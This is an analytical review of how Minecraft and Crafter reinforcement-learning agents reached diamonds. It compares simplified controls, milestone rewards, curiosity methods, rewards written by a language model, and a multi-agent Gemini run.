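Here subgoals generated by a video model, without a written list, improved on the policy alone by 22 percentage points. Subgoals taken from a recording of an expert completing the task added another 28. The tasks are far shorter than an hour of Minecraft, but running the same comparison on Dreamer 4, with the designer's list in place of the expert's recording, would show how much of its performance an automatically discovered list could recover.

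## What did the action space and observations supply besides rewards?

Dreamer 4 gave its agent a detailed plan but made it use a mouse and keyboard. DreamerV3 supplied less of a plan and much easier controls. In DreamerV3, blocks broke faster than normal, a single command crafted each item, and the agent received an exact count of everything it carried. Comparing these agents with each other, or either one with VPT, is therefore partly a comparison of interfaces.

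Milestone rewards let an agent find the steps one at a time, but it still has to find each one by chance, which easier controls make more likely.

### Holding down the attack button

Collecting a log in the native interface takes 60 consecutive attack steps. A policy that attacks at random on half of all steps would have less than a one-in-100-million chance of getting a single log, even if it faced a tree for all 16.8 billion steps of a VPT reinforcement learning run.

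Training helps less than one might expect, because most reinforcement learning agents sample each action from learned probabilities, and a single wrong action interrupts the attack.

| Chance of attacking at each step | Chance of 60 attacks in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 55% |

Hafner and colleagues say they changed how blocks break for this reason. Two features of DreamerV3 make the problem worse. It picks an action uniformly at random 1% of the time, so even a perfectly trained agent would fail to break a log on about 44% of attempts. It can also choose only one of its 25 actions at each step, so an untrained agent attacks on one step in 25 and has about a one in 10⁸⁴ chance of attacking 60 times in a row.

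Kanitscheider and colleagues made most of their agent's actions last four steps, so 60 attacks take 15 decisions. With that change alone, a policy that attacks half the time would get about 64,000 logs in a run as long as VPT's, if it always faced a tree. They note that the agent's 200 milliseconds between decisions is close to human reaction time, which is about 250 milliseconds. Their "channel attack" action reduced the 15 decisions to one.

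Hafner and colleagues cite that work as the precedent for their block-breaking setting, but the two changes differ. A channel attack takes as long as a player's attack, but the agent doesn't have to choose it repeatedly. Faster block breaking also saves game time, so DreamerV3 can dig further in an episode than a person could. The change is easy to make, and MineDojo, another Minecraft research platform, lists breaking speed among the conditions that users can customise.

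DreamerV3 started from random weights, so without some change that helped it hit blocks, it would hardly ever have earned the first of its twelve rewards. A news report, heise online's *Study*, understates the importance of this change by describing it as "a little help".

Jumping posed a smaller version of the same problem, because the jump key must be held for more than one step. DreamerV3's environment holds it for 200 milliseconds, and the agent can choose another action in that time, such as walking forward.

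### Eight crafting commands

DreamerV3's agent makes a crafting table with one command, whereas an agent using the native interface has to open the inventory, pick up planks with the cursor and place them in four squares of a grid.

The available actions also supply information about the task. According to PyPI's page for the environment, eight of the 25 actions make an item: planks, sticks, a crafting table, a furnace, an iron ingot and the three pickaxes. These are exactly the items on the twelve-item list that a player has to make. The player gets the other four (logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds) by attacking blocks. Five more actions place the table or furnace, or put a pickaxe in the agent's hand.

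Minecraft has more than 350 recipes, but the designers left nearly all of them out of the action space. DreamerV3 can't craft a sword or a torch, however long it trains. Anything it crafts, even by choosing commands at random, is useful for getting a diamond. Without the milestone rewards, the action space would still supply much of the list of items needed, though the agent would have to discover the order and quantities.

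Competition entrants also reduced the set of actions, for instance by dropping actions that human experts almost never used. One team let the camera turn along only one axis. Milani and colleagues report that entrants spent "a great deal of effort" shaping the actions, so the organisers planned to disguise them the next year.

Even the native interface involved some design. Baker and colleagues divided mouse movement into 11 sizes in each direction, with finer divisions for small movements, because dragging items takes more precision than looking around. This improved crafting in preliminary experiments, and Dreamer 4 uses the same scheme. The scheme helps an agent much less than a command for each recipe does, and it contains no information about which recipes matter.

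### Counts, pictures and the end of an episode

DreamerV3 receives a list of nearly 400 item counts, so it can read directly whether it has enough planks for a wooden pickaxe, which takes three planks plus sticks. It also receives its health, hunger and breath as numbers, and the name of the item in its hand.

Agents in the 2019 competition also received item counts, but only for the items needed to get a diamond, so their inputs singled out the relevant items in a way that DreamerV3's longer list doesn't. Part of this help made up for MineRL's images leaving out the row of items and the health bar that a player sees at the bottom of the screen, which the agent had no other way to check.

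VPT and Dreamer 4 see only the screen, so they have to open the inventory to see any items outside the nine slots along the bottom. Baker and colleagues shrank VPT's images to 128 × 128 pixels, the smallest size at which they could still make out the contents of menus. DreamerV3's 64 × 64 images would probably be too small for an agent that had to craft through menus. Dreamer 4's images have 56 times as many pixels as DreamerV3's.

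The rules for ending an episode also differ. Death ends the episode for DreamerV3 but not for VPT. The competition environment could end an episode before the agent picked up its diamond, so older agents' diamond rates may be slightly too low for a fair comparison.

| | MineRL competition (2019) | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block breaking | normal | normal | faster | normal |
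| Crafting | single commands | menus | single commands | menus |
| Jump key | pressed step by step | pressed step by step | held for 200 ms | pressed step by step |
| Available actions | movement and item commands, cut down by teams | 8,641 key combinations and 121 mouse movements | 25 | 23 keys and buttons, and 121 mouse movements |
| Image, in pixels | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 64 × 64 | 640 × 360 |
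| Inventory | counts of items needed for a diamond | on screen only | current and highest counts of all items | on screen only |
| Episode limit | 15 minutes | 10 minutes in reinforcement learning | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Death ends the episode | yes | no | yes | not stated |

The papers' own comparisons are less complete. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* compares the agents' images, crafting controls and hours of data, but leaves out DreamerV3's faster block breaking and held jumps. Hafner and colleagues describe DreamerV3's controls as those of the MineRL competition, although they explain their changes elsewhere in the paper. They also contrast their nine days on one GPU with VPT's nine days on 720 GPUs. VPT used those GPUs to learn from human video, which it needed largely because the native interface made exploration so hard. The difference in computing therefore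 can't be attributed to the learning algorithm alone.

### Similar rewards with different controls

Three projects trained agents from random weights with rewards for many intermediate items. The table leaves out DreamerV3 to show how much progress more ordinary algorithms made.

| | Baker and colleagues, random start | Kanitscheider and colleagues, bonus for every item | Hafner and colleagues, older algorithms |
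|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | native | long attacks, single-command crafting | faster blocks, single-command crafting |
| Item rewards | 15 kinds, most up to a set quantity | the requested item, plus a bonus for any of 107 | 12, once each |
| Algorithm | phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO | PPO | PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow |
| Game steps | about 16.8 billion | up to about 3.4 billion | 100 million |
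| Longest episode | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Furthest progress | occasional sticks | a few iron tools | iron pickaxe |

Ordinary algorithms got as far as iron with simplified controls, but an agent with a similar algorithm never learned to collect logs reliably using the native interface.

VPT's random-start agent did worst even though it had 168 times as many steps as Hafner and colleagues' agents and more detailed rewards, so those two differences can't easily explain this result.

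Other differences might have held back the agent that Baker and colleagues trained from scratch. Its episodes were a third as long as those Hafner and colleagues used, it had no item counts, and its 248-million-parameter network was built for learning from video. Baker and colleagues also trained it at the learning rate they used for their pretrained agents, whereas Hafner and colleagues tuned the learning rates of the older algorithms and used one 15 times as high for their PPO agent. An untrained agent may well need larger updates than one that can already play.

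Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent is more like VPT's in this respect. Both teams worked at OpenAI and used the same discount factor, the same bonus for unpredictable actions and nearly the same learning rate. With simplified controls, Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent, trained with PPO, learned to make several wooden tools even without the bonus for items it hadn't been asked for. But it often began an episode with items from the previous one, which VPT's agent never did.

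None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. A controlled experiment would involve training one algorithm on one set of rewards and restoring the normal controls one at a time, starting with block breaking. Hafner and colleagues report no such runs for DreamerV3 or the older algorithms. The arithmetic of 60 attacks suggests that block breaking matters first, since an agent that can't get wood has nothing to craft. How much the crafting commands and item counts add after that is unknown.

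### Is it fair to simplify the controls?

A person who wants a log holds down a button. Having to make the same decision 60 times comes from how reinforcement learning divides up time, and has little to do with planning a route to a diamond. Researchers who want to study long tasks have good reason to remove this repetition. Shared controls also make algorithms easier to compare, which is one of the purposes listed on the PyPI page for DreamerV3's environment. PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow had the same task as DreamerV3, so the controls don't explain why only DreamerV3 found diamonds.

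The objection is that each fix encodes a fact about the game that the agent would otherwise have to learn. Someone had to know that blocks break only under sustained attack, that a jump takes more than one step, and that eight of the more than 350 recipes lead to a diamond. Hafner and colleagues found some of the environment's faults by having people play it.

The eight crafting commands are more specific to collecting diamonds than the longer attacks that help an agent break blocks. Longer attacks would also help an agent gather wood for a house or dig a moat, and they don't indicate what to collect. The crafting commands would be of little use to an agent with a different goal. It makes sense to count the commands as part of the item list and the longer attacks as a general aid, even though the longer attacks may have done more to make learning possible.

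Baker and colleagues chose the native interface partly to avoid designing a special one. It also let their contractors play the ordinary game, kept the agent's actions close to those in the videos, and would work for other computer programs. But it made most simple tasks "near impossible" to learn from scratch. Their agent learned to hold down the attack button by imitating people, so human video partly replaced the changes that DreamerV3's designers made to the game.

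## Has any agent reached a diamond without milestone rewards?

Yes, some agents have, but only when the steps came from people or from a language model trained on text about the game. For instance, Patil and colleagues' Align-RUDDER learned the order of its subtasks from human recordings, was rewarded only for the diamond, and found one in one episode in a thousand. No published agent seems to have found a diamond in Minecraft after starting from random weights and receiving no reward before the diamond.

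An agent without milestone rewards should fail because it is so unlikely to reach a diamond by chance, but no published experiment has tested this directly. Some researchers may have tried, since runs that score zero are seldom published. The closest published experiments either start the agent near the diamonds or use a simpler game.

### A goal-only reward at diamond depth

In one experiment in *Auto MC-Reward*, the agent starts deep underground with an iron pickaxe, so it skips every stage before the search for diamonds. It succeeds if it sees diamond ore and gets within two blocks of it in 60,000 steps (50 minutes), even if it doesn't mine the ore.

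The agent had learned to play by imitation and succeeded in 38.9% of attempts before any reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained it further with several different rewards.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Script that digs in one direction and occasionally turns | 18.6% |
| Imitation only | 38.9% |
| Further training, reward only for success | 0.5% |
| Further training, reward for curiosity | 39.3% |
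| Further training, reward for repeating its own past successes | 39.7% |
| Further training, reward for images that match a description of the task | 40.5% |
| Further training, reward written by a language model | 45.2% |

Further training with the goal-only reward made the agent worse. On average, it got only 17 blocks from its starting point, compared with 102 before the training. In the videos, it often tilted its head up and got stuck because it could no longer break the blocks around it.

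This is weak evidence about what a long run could achieve. Training lasted 256,000 frames, which is under four hours of play and a little more than four full-length attempts. The discount factor was 0.99, so a diamond 50 seconds away kept about 0.004% of its value. It's also odd that the agent changed so much, since it received so few rewards and the researchers penalised it for drifting from the imitation policy. They rescaled rewards according to the agent's returns, which may have magnified noise when nearly all returns were zero. Hafner and colleagues suspected that PPO had the same problem in their own experiments.

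Still, a diamond-only reward failed here on the last of the twelve items, even though the policy could already do the task more than a third of the time.

### Crafter with and without its rewards

Experiments without milestone rewards are easier to run in Crafter, a small 2D game modelled on Minecraft and introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021). The player sees part of a 64 × 64 grid from above and has to eat, drink, sleep and fight off monsters. One of the 17 actions collects whatever is in front of the player, and each tool has its own crafting action.

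Crafter's designer defined 22 *achievements*, such as collecting wood, placing a table and waking up safely after sleeping. An agent earns one point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also gains 0.1 points for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each one it loses. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the achievements as a hierarchy up to eight levels deep, with the diamond at the deepest level. Nine of the 22 are steps on the way to the diamond. Another twelve, such as eating a cow or making a sword, are not, so Crafter's list leads to the diamond less directly than MineRL's does.

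Researchers can test agents with these rewards or without them. Either way, an agent gets a million steps of play, and its score is

S = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

where sᵢ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i. This formula favours breadth. Raising the diamond rate from 0% to 1% helps the score about 13 times as much as raising the wood rate from 90% to 95%.

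Hafner tested two agents rewarded only for curiosity. RND seeks out images unlike those it has seen before. Plan2Explore uses a learned world model to seek situations from which it expects to learn the most. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each player completed the steps towards a diamond. For comparison, it includes random play, DreamerV2 (the predecessor of DreamerV3) trained on the achievement rewards, and five people who had practised for several hours.

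| Step | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2, with rewards | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Place table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42.7 | 100 |
| Collect coal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.7 | 86 |
| Place furnace | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 32 |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 78 |
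| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26 |
| Collect diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 |
| Crafter score | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 50.5 |

Comparing Plan2Explore with DreamerV2 comes close to the experiment that is missing from Minecraft. Hafner built Plan2Explore on top of DreamerV2 and kept the same settings, so the main difference is whether the agent was rewarded for achievements or for finding new information. With achievement rewards, the agent made a wooden pickaxe 18 times as often and collected stone about 85 times as often.

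PPO and Rainbow scored 4.6 and 4.3 with the rewards. These scores are much closer to the curious agents' than to DreamerV2's, so the rewards alone weren't enough for a high score within a million steps.

Neither of Hafner's tests rewards only the diamond. But DreamerV2 had all 22 rewards and never found a diamond in ten training runs, so a version rewarded only for diamonds would almost certainly have had no reward to learn from in the same time. To get a Crafter agent that focused on diamonds, *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raised the diamond's reward to 50 points and kept rewards for other achievements.

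### Better curiosity

Curious agents may have done badly in Crafter because they were rewarded for the wrong kind of curiosity. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with adults and children who played Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The human players were given no goal and shown no score. The adults beat the curious agents on every measure of exploration. An agent trained on achievement rewards also beat the curious agents on most measures, and matched the adults on the average share of achievements per episode.

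People who explored well tended to visit a wide variety of situations and gain more control over what happened next. They didn't necessarily try the most new combinations of action and situation, perhaps because most such combinations do nothing. This suggests that a reward for control would help agents more than a reward for surprise. The adults also had the advantage of already knowing that axes, tables and furnaces are useful.

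Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, tried a reward based on what happens further in the future. They trained a network to recognise which later situations follow from a given situation and action. The agent gets more reward when this link is harder for the network to recognise. The agent therefore seeks out places from which many different futures are possible, and random noise on the screen doesn't distract it.

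With no task rewards, the C-TeC agent unlocked more achievements than RND and two other curiosity methods in Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter that runs 250 times as fast. However, the measure adds up the success rates of all the achievements, so an agent can raise its total by drinking water more often as well as by mining iron. The result shows progress in reward-free exploration, but it doesn't measure how close such an agent is to collecting a diamond.

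### Working out the order from the rewards

Other researchers kept Crafter's rewards but had the agent work out how the achievements depend on each other. The agent is told only that it has earned a point, not which achievement it has just unlocked.

Zhou and Garg (2023), in *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward*, found a way to tell the achievements apart. Each achievement earns a point only once per episode, so any two points in the same episode must come from different achievements. Their method, SEA, has four steps:

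1. An ordinary agent plays for 200 million steps, and a program records what happened whenever it earned a point.
2. A network learns to give the events in each episode descriptions that are as different as possible. The program then groups similar descriptions across episodes, and each group stands for one achievement.
3. If achievement A came before achievement B in nearly every episode that contains B, the program treats A as a prerequisite of B.
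4. A controller picks an achievement whose prerequisites the agent has already met, and a policy trained for that achievement takes over. In 40% of its choices, the controller sends the agent to look for something new instead.

The ordinary agent had learned 17 achievements but had never made an iron pickaxe or collected a diamond. SEA sorted these 17 almost perfectly and got all but 11 of the 272 possible dependencies among them right. After another 300 million steps, it found a diamond in 4.21% of episodes. The ordinary agent found none in a billion steps, even with an added curiosity reward.

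All of these agents received the same reward for each achievement, so the gain came from working out the order of the achievements and using it. But Zhou and Garg had changed the game so that the player couldn't lose health, and so couldn't die from hunger or monsters. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) compared methods over the usual million steps, and SEA scored only 1.22, less than random play had in Hafner's tests.

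Moon and colleagues first improved PPO's score from 8.17 to 15.60 with a larger network and some changes to how it learns. They then tested whether the agent had learned the order of the achievements by itself. A simple classifier given the agent's internal state correctly predicted the next achievement in 44.9% of cases, far better than a random guess among 22.

To strengthen this ability, they trained the network to link each moment of play with the next achievement in the same episode, and to match the same achievement across episodes. The classifier's accuracy rose to 73.6% and the agent's score to 21.79. Within a million steps, the agent collected iron in more than 3% of episodes, made iron tools in about 0.01%, and found diamonds in some training runs.

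Like the learning-progress curriculum, both methods learn an order among goals that a designer has already chosen. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method on an agent without rewards. SEA would have nothing to sort into groups without such rewards. Zhou and Garg argue that designers can be less careful with their lists because SEA learns which achievements help with others. This does reduce the designer's work, but the designer still has to list the useful steps.

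### How much a 2D result says about Minecraft

Crafter is much easier to explore than Minecraft. A random player in Crafter collected wood in about a quarter of episodes and occasionally made a wooden pickaxe, while a random player using Minecraft's native interface almost never gets a log. Crafter's player doesn't have to aim, hold down a button or arrange items in a menu. Hafner designed Crafter to speed up research towards Minecraft, not to replace Minecraft.

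If a curious agent found diamonds in Crafter, it would show that an agent can discover a chain of eight dependent steps without being given a list of them, when each step takes a single command. It would still be unclear whether the agent could do the same in a 3D world where one step can take thousands of actions.

An agent that can't reach iron in Crafter, the easier game, wouldn't necessarily fail in Minecraft, because Crafter's tests allow only a million steps. In Moon and colleagues' comparison, DreamerV3 never made an iron tool in Crafter, even with achievement rewards. In Minecraft, where it had 100 times as many steps, the same algorithm eventually found a diamond in every run. The gap between agents with and without rewards probably carries over to Minecraft better than the zero scores at the bottom of the table do.

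### A language model that writes the rewards

If exploration can't find the route and nobody wants to write out rewards by hand, a language model can write them instead. *Auto MC-Reward* describes a system in which GPT-4 writes the reward as a short program and revises it after seeing how the agent fails. The researchers gave GPT-4 three roles:

1. The *Reward Designer* reads a description of the task and writes a Python function. Its inputs include the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, the agent's health and everywhere it has been.
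2. The *Reward Critic* checks the code for errors and for mismatches with the task. It can send the code back up to three times. The agent then trains with the approved reward.
3. The *Trajectory Analyzer* reads the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggests why they failed. The Designer uses these suggestions to write the next version.

GPT-4 decides only the direction of each reward, and the researchers fixed the sizes:

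R = sign(main) + 0.1 × sign(hint)

The main part covers success and serious failures such as death, while the hint covers progress along the way, such as getting closer to a tree.

The revisions for the diamond search show how easily a reward can encourage the wrong behaviour. The first version rewarded movement, so the agent earned points by walking back and forth. GPT-4 changed the reward to favour places the agent hadn't visited. The agent was also dying in lava, so the next version penalised it for having lava in view. The agent then looked up or down, which hid the lava but made it impossible to explore. After GPT-4 limited how far the agent could tilt its view, the agent learned to turn away from the lava and keep digging.

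The final agent escaped 70% of its encounters with lava, up from 46.8% before this training. Most of the benefit came from revising the reward. With only the Designer's first version of the reward, the agent found diamond ore in 35.1% of attempts, below the 38.9% it reached by imitation alone.

Starting from nothing in a forest, the complete agent obtained a diamond in 36.5% of attempts. But the agent trained only by imitation, with no reward of any kind, already did so in 28.8%, so the written rewards added 7.7 percentage points. The rewards helped more on plains, where trees are scarce. The complete agent obtained a diamond there in 28.1% of attempts, and the imitation agent never did.

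The imitation agent learned the route from *Ghost in the Minecraft* (GITM), an earlier agent that combines a language model, written knowledge about the game and hand-written controls. GITM can read the positions of nearby blocks directly and obtains a diamond in 55% of attempts. The researchers recorded 153 hours of GITM attempting the diamond task and trained their agent to copy it from screen images and location coordinates.

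The agent with the 28.8% result therefore clearly reached diamonds without milestone rewards, though it did so by copying an agent that had been given the route. The researchers also chose which stages to improve (getting logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds), and GPT-4 wrote the rewards within each stage. The prompts included a brief outline of the task but no advice on strategy, such as avoiding lava.

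### Language models that choose their own tasks

Voyager, a language-model agent from 2023, has no such list of stages. A language model proposes the next task based on the agent's inventory and what it has already done. It then writes a program to carry out the task and adds the programs that work to a library of skills. According to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, researchers have mostly reported results for agents of this kind on Minecraft's ordinary tech tree, such as obtaining diamond tools.

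That paper, published by Google DeepMind in October 2026, describes a run that went much further. The researchers put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into a new random world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. The agents received no strategy, roles or list of items. Their other instructions were the same as for any task, such as to check the result of each action and write down lessons for the team.

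Ten minutes after the first program ran, one agent used the game's chat to suggest dividing the work. Soon one player was looking for food, another was smelting iron and making tools, a third was preparing a portal to the next part of the game, and the fourth had gone underground for diamonds. Within two hours they had iron tools, diamonds and a working portal. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

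The instructions never mentioned diamonds. An agent that had to discover their use by exploration would first have had to find some by chance, but these agents sent a player to get them near the start of the game. The model had learned the order of the items from its training text. The researchers acknowledge this in their list of limitations, where they note that the run doesn't test whether the model can play "a game it has never seen".

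The agents did learn other things by trial and error. Nineteen minutes in, one of them warned the team about a quirk in how their software handled crafting, and 655 of their programs include the fix. They also wrote rules for fighting the dragon after it repeatedly killed them. They took about 21 hours to work out that crystals on tall pillars were healing the dragon, although this is common knowledge among players. The agents had read about the game, but evidently they didn't always use the facts they needed.

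### What Mineflayer supplied

Like Voyager, the agents played through Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft players with JavaScript, instead of looking at a screen and pressing keys. An agent might write a program to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, then read a text report of what happened. Half of the programs ran for less than 34 seconds.

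Mineflayer reports the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, including blocks hidden behind rock. A separate plugin plans routes around obstacles. Together they removed most of the problems earlier designers faced, such as recognising ore in the dark and holding down the attack button. Detecting ore through stone also makes diamonds much easier to find. The researchers write that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder".

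However, Mineflayer does not provide a plan. Programs can use it to craft any item the game allows, whereas DreamerV3 has a short list of crafting commands. The interface gave the Gemini agents a lot of information about where things were, but did not specify which ones to collect.

The run was also on Easy difficulty, and there was only one, so we can't tell how often the agents would succeed. This matters less for diamonds than for the dragon, since language-model agents had obtained diamonds before.

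### Does a model's reading count as designer knowledge?

Nobody wrote an item list for the Gemini agents, and Google DeepMind's researchers could have asked them to build a castle instead by changing one paragraph. DreamerV3's reward was made for collecting diamonds and would be of little use for building a castle. If designer knowledge means what people add to an agent for one task, the Gemini agents had almost none.

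Yet the model learned the order from text people had written, much as VPT learned from their videos. It makes most sense to count both the text and the videos as human data, and to use "designer knowledge" only for lists made for a particular task. An agent with either human data or designer knowledge doesn't have to discover the tech tree.

An engineer who only wants diamonds can use either kind of help, but a researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm can find a long chain of steps by itself learns very little from the Gemini run. Minecraft is among the most thoroughly documented games, so it is a poor test of discovery for a model trained on internet text.

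Lists of items are still useful for measuring such agents. *EviCraft* (2026), a test for Minecraft agents, asks them to progress towards opening the portal to the dragon's world and scores them on 22 milestones worth 10 to 300 points each. Because its designers chose these values, *EviCraft* also reports how many runs reach each milestone. The list records how far an agent got, and it becomes a hint only if the agent sees it or trains on the score.

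Changing the recipes, as Yu and Lu did with ADAM, could help separate discovery from recall, because what a model has read about the game would then be wrong. The Gemini agents played only the ordinary game. In an altered one, they would have to notice that their first plan had failed and find the new order by trial and error, with no guide to copy and no reward for getting closer.
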